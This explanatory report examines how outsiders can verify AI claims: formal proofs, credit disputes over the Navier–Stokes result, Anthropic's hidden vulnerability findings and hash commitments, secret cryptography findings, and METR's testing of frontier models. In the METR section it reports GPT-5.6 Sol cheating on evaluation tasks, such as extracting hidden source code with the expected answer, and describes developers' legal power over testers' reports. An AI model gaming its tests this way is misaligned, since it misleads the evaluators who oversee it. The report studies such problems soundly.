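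Con-leche was a response to this problem. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still cause an error. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers therefore also made a version in a second programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to recur. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if several programs with different authors contained errors that this proof happens to trigger. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also says that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

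### What people still have to read

A kernel confirms that the proof matches the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

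People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A more dangerous mistake makes the statement true but too easy to prove. If someone accidentally required *a* and *b* to be zero and *c* to be positive, the proof would take one line and Lean would accept it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check because it is one line and uses definitions experts had already checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, is much harder to check. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The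 proof is some evidence, because most errors would make the statement false, but an error could also have made the statement easier to prove.

Readers can also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the main result.

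A written proof may be wrong even when the theorem has been formally proved. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair it or replace it with another. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem without verifying the paper's argument.

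A formal proof also doesn't have to be one that people understand. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them, and it takes the missing parts from the Lean files.

### Results without a certificate

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, said in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

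Searching old papers this well is useful, but Weil had claimed a different ability. A Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake, because the published solutions could all have been correct. Finding it required searching the literature or asking Bloom.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scoring 35 points out of 42. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so people had to grade them. The contest's official markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its own.

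OpenAI published its answers, so anyone qualified could check them for errors, and its marks may well have been right. But it still matters who chose the markers, because 35 was the minimum score for a gold medal that year, and losing one point for a gap in an argument would have reduced the result to silver.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under these equations, a smoothly flowing fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the theorem, and the dispute is about where the ideas came from.

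Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they had a breakthrough on simpler fluid equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. On 1 September the company's staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started.

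Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent the first prompt. After some delay, OpenAI agreed that it had done so in the past few days, after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, "I did not get an answer."

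OpenAI denies using the work and says its researchers and agents did not access the mathematicians' private data. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI could not at first rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the August breakthrough was not in its training data. But the collaboration began long before those two months, and OpenAI's statement does not cover the earlier drafts.

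The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of copying. Buckmaster himself credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years, so a model could have reached a similar approach from published papers. OpenAI's own account shows, however, that it had some outside help, since a rumour that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend a lot of computing power on it.

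OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Its paper lists "OpenAI" as the only author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this byline makes it impossible to tell what the company's staff contributed and what its agents did.

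Anthropic faced a similar complaint the same month, after it said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

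### Who holds the records

These complaints raise three possibilities, each of which would leave different evidence: that the model learned from private work during training, that the model or the company's staff saw the work later, or that people steered the model to the answer.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with dates | Whether the model had learned from the drafts | The AI company |
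| Logs of access to user data | Whether staff or agents opened the drafts | The AI company |
| Prompts and transcripts of the run | What people suggested, and when | The AI company |
| Users' own sessions | What they had told the model, and when | The users and the AI company |
| Dated drafts and Lean files | What the researchers had already found | The researchers |

The transcripts should be the easiest to interpret. If OpenAI's first prompt gave only the official statement of the problem, its agents deserve much more credit than if the prompt also described the method. Alpöge has said that he chose the general direction of the Riemann proof and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The transcripts of their sessions should show which of them suggested each step.

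Training data is harder to interpret. An outside examiner could search it for distinctive passages from Buckmaster's drafts. Finding them would show that the training data included the material, but not that the model's result depended on it. A search that found nothing would not rule out that the material was included, because de-identified data can contain summaries or reworded versions that a search would miss.

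A better test would borrow from Pfungst's work with Clever Hans and change only what the model could have known. OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with all the data from its users' Codex sessions and one without, and give both the same prompts. If the second also found the proof, the drafts were not necessary. Retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so OpenAI is unlikely to do it to settle an argument about credit. An older model from before the collaboration would be a cheaper substitute, but its failure might only mean that it was less capable.

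Researchers can protect themselves with less effort by publishing a hash commitment to a draft before putting it into an AI system, which would later prove that the draft existed by that date. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had done this, they could have shown exactly what they had before 1 September. They would still have needed OpenAI's records to show whether any of it reached the model.

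## Claims whose evidence must stay secret: Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. It withheld nearly all the evidence, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that developers had not yet released fixes for over 99% of the flaws. Anthropic also kept the model from the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first.

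Carlini and colleagues recognised that some of these claims would be hard for outsiders to verify. They described a few flaws openly, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had already been patched. For 15 documents they could not yet release, they published hash commitments, the kind of code that could have dated Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts.

### A commitment worked by hand

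A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. Suppose Maria knows which room of a museum has a broken window lock. She wants to be able to prove later that she knew on Monday, without telling burglars now. She uses a simple rule: start from zero, and for each letter multiply the running total by 7, add the letter's place in the alphabet, and keep the last three digits. For "ATTIC" this gives:

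| Letter | Calculation | Total kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 × 7 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| T | 1 × 7 + 20 = 27 | 27 |
| T | 27 × 7 + 20 = 209 | 209 |
| I | 209 × 7 + 9 = 1,472 | 472 |
| C | 472 × 7 + 3 = 3,307 | 307 |

Maria publishes 307 on Monday. After the museum fixes the lock, she reveals the word "ATTIC", and anyone can repeat the sum to check that it gives 307. If she claimed the word was "CELLAR" instead, the sum would give 155.

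Her rule is too weak for real use. A burglar could try every room name until one gave 307, and Maria could easily find a second word with the same code, because there are only 1,000. Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard hash function. The version in the April post has about 10⁶⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. A long technical report is also much harder to guess than the name of a room.

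Even a perfect hash function shows only that the document existed, unchanged, when Maria published the code. She may have been wrong about the lock. The window may be too high for a burglar to reach, or a guard may have told her about it. Likewise, Anthropic's hashes do not show that a flaw is real, that it is serious, or that the model found it. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty". Once Anthropic reveals a report, outsiders can test whether the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. They would need the transcript of the run to find out whether the model worked alone.

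Maria could also cheat by publishing a code for every room and revealing only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, she would have to keep all her codes on display, including the wrong ones.

### The promised schedule

Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. If it had reported every flaw by 7 April, the last deadline would have fallen by 20 August. Anthropic did not list the reporting dates with the hashes, so outsiders cannot work out the exact deadlines. A copy of the post saved on 17 July still showed all 15 hashes without their documents, but only flaws reported before early March would have been overdue by then. It remains unconfirmed whether Anthropic replaced every hash on time.

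Anthropic started a larger ledger of commitments on 22 May. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted ten findings in it that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit with their details still hidden (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so these were not necessarily broken promises. But Anthropic did not update the ledger until about the start of September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so for more than three months nobody could use it to check whether Anthropic was keeping to its schedule.

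The ledger deals with Maria's trick of publishing a code for every room. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company never removes a hash and that withdrawn and duplicate findings stay on the list. However, an entry withdrawn before its details came out shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders cannot learn what Anthropic got wrong.

Each entry has a "date committed", which Anthropic takes from its own records and which can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or listed it. An outsider can prove only the date on which someone other than Anthropic first saved a copy of the entry, although Anthropic had described the committed dates as provable in May.

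### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) covers the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These were its figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced |
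| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside firms examined it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged it real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | The software's maintainers received a checked report |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Anthropic sent the report without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix |

Anthropic reported 5,087 findings in total and sent 63% of them without outside review, some because maintainers had asked for all findings. In April it had said that contractors would validate every report by hand before it was sent, but warned that it might have to relax this and promised to announce any change beforehand.

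The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. If the same rate held for the rest, about 35,800 candidates would be real. If only half of the unreviewed ones were real, the total would be about 21,800, or 57% of all candidates.

The 6,376 candidates the firms have reviewed would be more than enough to settle this if they had been chosen at random, but Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most severe. A working demonstration makes a flaw easier for Claude to rate as severe and for a firm to confirm, so the unreviewed candidates may contain more false alarms. The bias could conceivably run the other way if Claude tends to exaggerate the severity of the flaws it gets wrong. Anthropic could find out by giving the firms 400 unreviewed candidates chosen at random. That would be enough to estimate the rate of false alarms to within about five percentage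 points, and would take about 6% as much reviewing as the firms have already done.

"Confirmed" is also a broad category that includes bugs someone had already reported and real bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

### How many of the flaws are serious?

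Carlini and colleagues based the April claim about flaws of high or critical severity partly on 198 reports. Outside reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of them. That figure has held up well, since by November the firms had rated 1,868 findings on the ledger and agreed with Claude on 88%.

Most of that agreement, though, concerns flaws that both rated "high". Of the 302 findings that Claude rated "critical", the firms agreed with that rating for 170, or 56%. Maintainers disagreed with Claude more. Among the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also tend to play down its faults.

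The firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings high or critical. So there is good evidence for thousands of real flaws, and firms hired by Anthropic judged more than a thousand to be serious. The claim of "thousands of serious flaws" is plausible, because the comparison leaves out about 4,000 other confirmed findings, but nobody can check it from the published figures.

### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

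VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the November ledger to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the count:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
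| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The 4,866 and the 217 add up to 5,083, four short of Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports, but VulnCheck counts 217 fixes where Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger marks as "fixed". Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

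The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, while Anthropic's 629 patches are 12% of the flaws it reported. The lower percentage counts thousands of flaws as unfixed even though nobody has told the maintainers about them. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", although most are still published only as hashes. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its products.

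VulnCheck had better evidence about duplicates. It counted 2 in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic confirmed that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings, and lowered three of its totals. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting them publicly, but maintainers had already received the duplicate reports.

Maintainers' experience is also the best available evidence on reports that skipped outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. This is far below the firms' 94.2% confirmation rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that pose no security risk, and many people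 had already searched curl for flaws. Still, the gap is a good reason not to apply the firms' rate to reports they never saw.

### What Britain's testers could examine

Outsiders could still test the model while the flaws stayed secret. AISI, the British government's testing body, gave it "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack it had also used on other models. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

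The model succeeded 73% of the time on separate, expert-level security puzzles, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It solved more than 85% of easier ones, but other leading models matched or nearly matched that result (UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*). Its advantage was clearest when it had to carry out many steps in a row.

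In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The increase from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower" do prove that a model can complete it.

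These tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks, because AISI chose the tasks and Anthropic did not grade them. AISI noted that it had directed the model to attack and given it access to vulnerable networks. The simulations could not show whether the thousands of secret flaws in other people's software were real.

### The highlight reel

Soon after the April announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026), they asked how often the model had flagged sound code. Agreement over severity could not show this, and they cited research in which similar models found nearly every real bug but also reported plausible, nonexistent ones in corrected code. The dashboard later showed how many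 of the findings the firms reviewed were false alarms, but it still does not give a false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output.

They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. That weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could recognise such flaws. But Aisle had given the smaller models the relevant pieces of code, and spotting a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole program without knowing whether it contains one.

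Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the models differed more in exploiting flaws. Given the same set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so these were not attacks on Firefox as people use it. Most outsiders could not repeat the comparison because they had no access to Mythos Preview.

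Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had access to Claude Mythos Preview and reported finding 271 vulnerabilities with it, according to SecurityWeek. A software maker's own report is better evidence than a hired reviewer's opinion, because the maker knows the code and has to fix it. But Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model, and those with disappointing results had less reason to publicise them.

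### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

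Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on two other cryptographic schemes. Before publishing, it had asked academics whether the results were valid, given the US government advance copies, and given the designers of one scheme, HAWK, a month's warning. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing that attack endangered no one, whereas the December findings concern algorithms now in use.

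The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat. For now, the public has to decide how far to trust these statements.

They are good evidence that the weaknesses exist. The British agency has experts who can judge such a result, and its reputation would suffer if the weaknesses turned out not to be real. The companies also responded to the findings by bringing forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which will take money and effort.

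But the sources are less independent than they look, because the US government heard from the companies and the British agency heard from the US government. The British confirmation adds a great deal if British mathematicians worked through the full method, but little if they read a summary and trusted their American colleagues. The agency could say which of these happened without helping an attacker. It could also say whether its staff ran the attack against a deliberately weakened version of the algorithm, and whether anyone tried to prove the companies wrong.

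The reassurance that there is "no immediate threat" deserves less confidence than the warning. It is a forecast about what attackers can do and how soon others will rediscover the method, and officials who want to avoid a panic have a reason to make it. The National Security Agency also has conflicting interests, because it both breaks codes and protects American ones.

The confirmation is even weaker evidence about AI, because an agency can establish that a cryptographic weakness is real without knowing how much of the work a model did. The announcement left out most of the information needed to assess a capability claim, including how much people helped and how many attempts failed. The available information is enough for a bank to start replacing its cryptography sooner, but it gives researchers very little basis for judging how good the unreleased models are at mathematics.

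### Zero-knowledge proofs

Some secret attacks are easy to demonstrate. If a company says it can recover secret keys, an outsider can create a new pair of keys, send the company the public one, and check whether the company can return the secret one. The outsider learns which algorithm is broken but not how the attack works.

An attack that is faster than any known before but still far too slow to run can't be verified by running it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, distinguishes such attacks from those that can be run. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, which took a few hours. Anthropic's other July result, a subtle speed-up in attacking the AES cipher, was much harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but publishing it would reveal the method.

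A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Maria has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to a colour-blind friend. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If she were guessing, she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. If she succeeds, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

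Modern versions replace the friend with a calculation, which produces a file showing that somebody ran a particular public program on a secret input and got a particular result. In March 2026 Google's Quantum AI group used one when it lowered its estimate of the size of quantum computer needed to break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin. It kept its new circuit designs secret but published a proof that it had circuits of the stated size that gave correct answers on thousands of test inputs.

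The next month, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof for an even better circuit. The circuit did not exist, but the proof passed the same check. The company's researchers had exploited bugs in the program that Google wrote to test the circuits. Google then fixed the bugs. As with Lean, someone has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. Google's proof also covered only the circuits, while its estimate of the computer's size depended on further assumptions about hardware.

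Anthropic and OpenAI would also have difficulty using a zero-knowledge proof because it hides the method but not the statement being proved, and they have not even said which algorithms are weak. They could try to prove that at least one algorithm on a list of ten has a weakness, though they would first have to define "weakness" in a way a program can test. For claims about what a model can do, the main obstacle is that proving a large model produced a given answer takes far more computing than producing the answer.

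### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. In 2025 Meta began using enclaves so that AI on its servers could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them.

Anthropic could use an enclave to answer part of Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. Many of the flaws Claude finds are memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues explain that standard tools can automatically tell real ones from imaginary ones. Anthropic could put its secret test files into the enclave along with the public software they are meant to crash. A program inspected by outsiders would run every file and publish only the number that caused a memory error. This would work for candidate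 flaws that no firm has reviewed, without revealing any of them. The count would not show how serious the errors were or whether a model had found them without help.

In October 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and so forge attestations, by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Anthropic would have if it ran the enclave in its own building. A neutral laboratory would therefore have to host the server, and everyone would still have to trust the company that made the chip.

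## Outside testing of frontier models: what METR and government institutes can see

Testers of unreleased models depend on the developer for access, time and often background information. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it chose the tasks, but Anthropic decided whether it could have the model. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, regularly depends on developers in the same way. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to run them.

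In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and ended up with three very different scores.

### What OpenAI gave METR

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing to. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and provided a guide to setting up Codex, its programming agent.

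METR never held a copy of Sol and used it through an API, which let METR's software send requests to the model on the company's computers. METR does not say how many days it had to evaluate Sol, but it had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its summary of that evaluation.

METR mainly wanted to know whether Sol could automate AI research. No short test can measure that directly, so METR began with software tasks that people had also done.

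### Measuring ability in human hours

METR usually measures models by their 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR times people with the relevant expertise on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the human time doubles:

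| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% time horizon is one hour, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, and the lower figure is more relevant to a customer who needs reliable work. The horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model might finish an hour-long task in two minutes. A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model could replace someone for any given hour of their day, because much of what people do at work has no clear criterion for success.

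The time humans need for a task is a sensible scale because METR found that it strongly predicted which tasks a model would solve, but the relationship is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a horizon that doubles at a steady pace does not necessarily mean steady progress.

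The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

### Three results for one model

METR ran Sol in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that scaffold. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and the decision changed the result enormously:

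| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards the tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a reasonable way to score what the model did, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the tasks can inflate the success rate, because a model may cheat most on the tasks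 it finds hardest.

GPT-5.4, an earlier model than Sol, had a similar problem. OpenAI says METR's estimate for it fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed its successes and disqualified some of them. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who used different wording might have seen less cheating.

METR did not consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that Sol would not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but part of the evidence for it came from Sol's developer.

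METR's conclusion was also narrower than OpenAI's. METR judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, states that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's evaluation does not confirm OpenAI's claim about the "High" threshold.

### When the tasks run out

Time horizons become unreliable when a model can solve nearly every task in the set. Suppose the longest tasks take a person eight hours, there are 20 of them, and the odds again halve with each doubling of length:

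| Eight-hour tasks solved | Odds of success | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 17 to 3 | 45 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 9 to 1 | 72 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 19 to 1 | 152 hours |

Two more successes would more than triple the estimated time horizon, and a model that solved all 20 tasks would have no finite estimate. The tester has no tasks of 45 hours or more, so these figures come entirely from extending the curve.

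METR was already having trouble measuring long time horizons in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and has more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Timing people on more of these tasks would be expensive, because timing three experts on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work.

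In June 2026, as a shortcut, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping the failures would show roughly where the model's abilities ended. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

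METR has also proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. If an agent cheaply found a 6% improvement and then got stuck, people would catch up at about $15,000. This approach avoids timing people on ever longer tasks, but it works only where someone can measure the improvement.

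Much research has no such measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included work that calls for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Other researchers might judge the evaluations differently, but METR's verdict is still a good reason not to treat a long time horizon on software tasks as a forecast for research in general.

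### Who approves the text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change any conclusions or soften any language because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

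Sato, who works at METR, listed some of the material removed from an earlier report after OpenAI's review, including details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Under a similar arrangement with Anthropic, METR drafts a summary, Anthropic can edit it, and METR signs off on the final text.

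There is no sign that either company has used these rights to hide a bad result. But readers would have little way of knowing, because a blocked conclusion looks the same from outside as one that METR never reached.

METR got better terms for a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing, though they cannot weigh it.

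### What each level of access can show

A tester who can only send questions to a model can support fewer claims than one who can also inspect its internals and train it further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it. The last column gives an example of a claim each level could support.

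| Level | What the tester gets | When it may be suitable | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's outputs and minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models | "It did this task in our tests" |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internals and substantial information | Large gains in ability | "It failed even when we built on the developer's best methods" |
| AL3 | All its internals, further training and comprehensive information | Sudden leaps in ability, or when a release depends on the result | "It failed even after we trained it for the task" |

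Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" if testers see only a model's outputs, even if these include the chain of thought and come from a version without safeguards. By that definition, METR had black-box access to Sol. This access was enough to show that Sol could solve particular tasks, but it was a weak basis for claims about what Sol could not do, because METR could not train it further.

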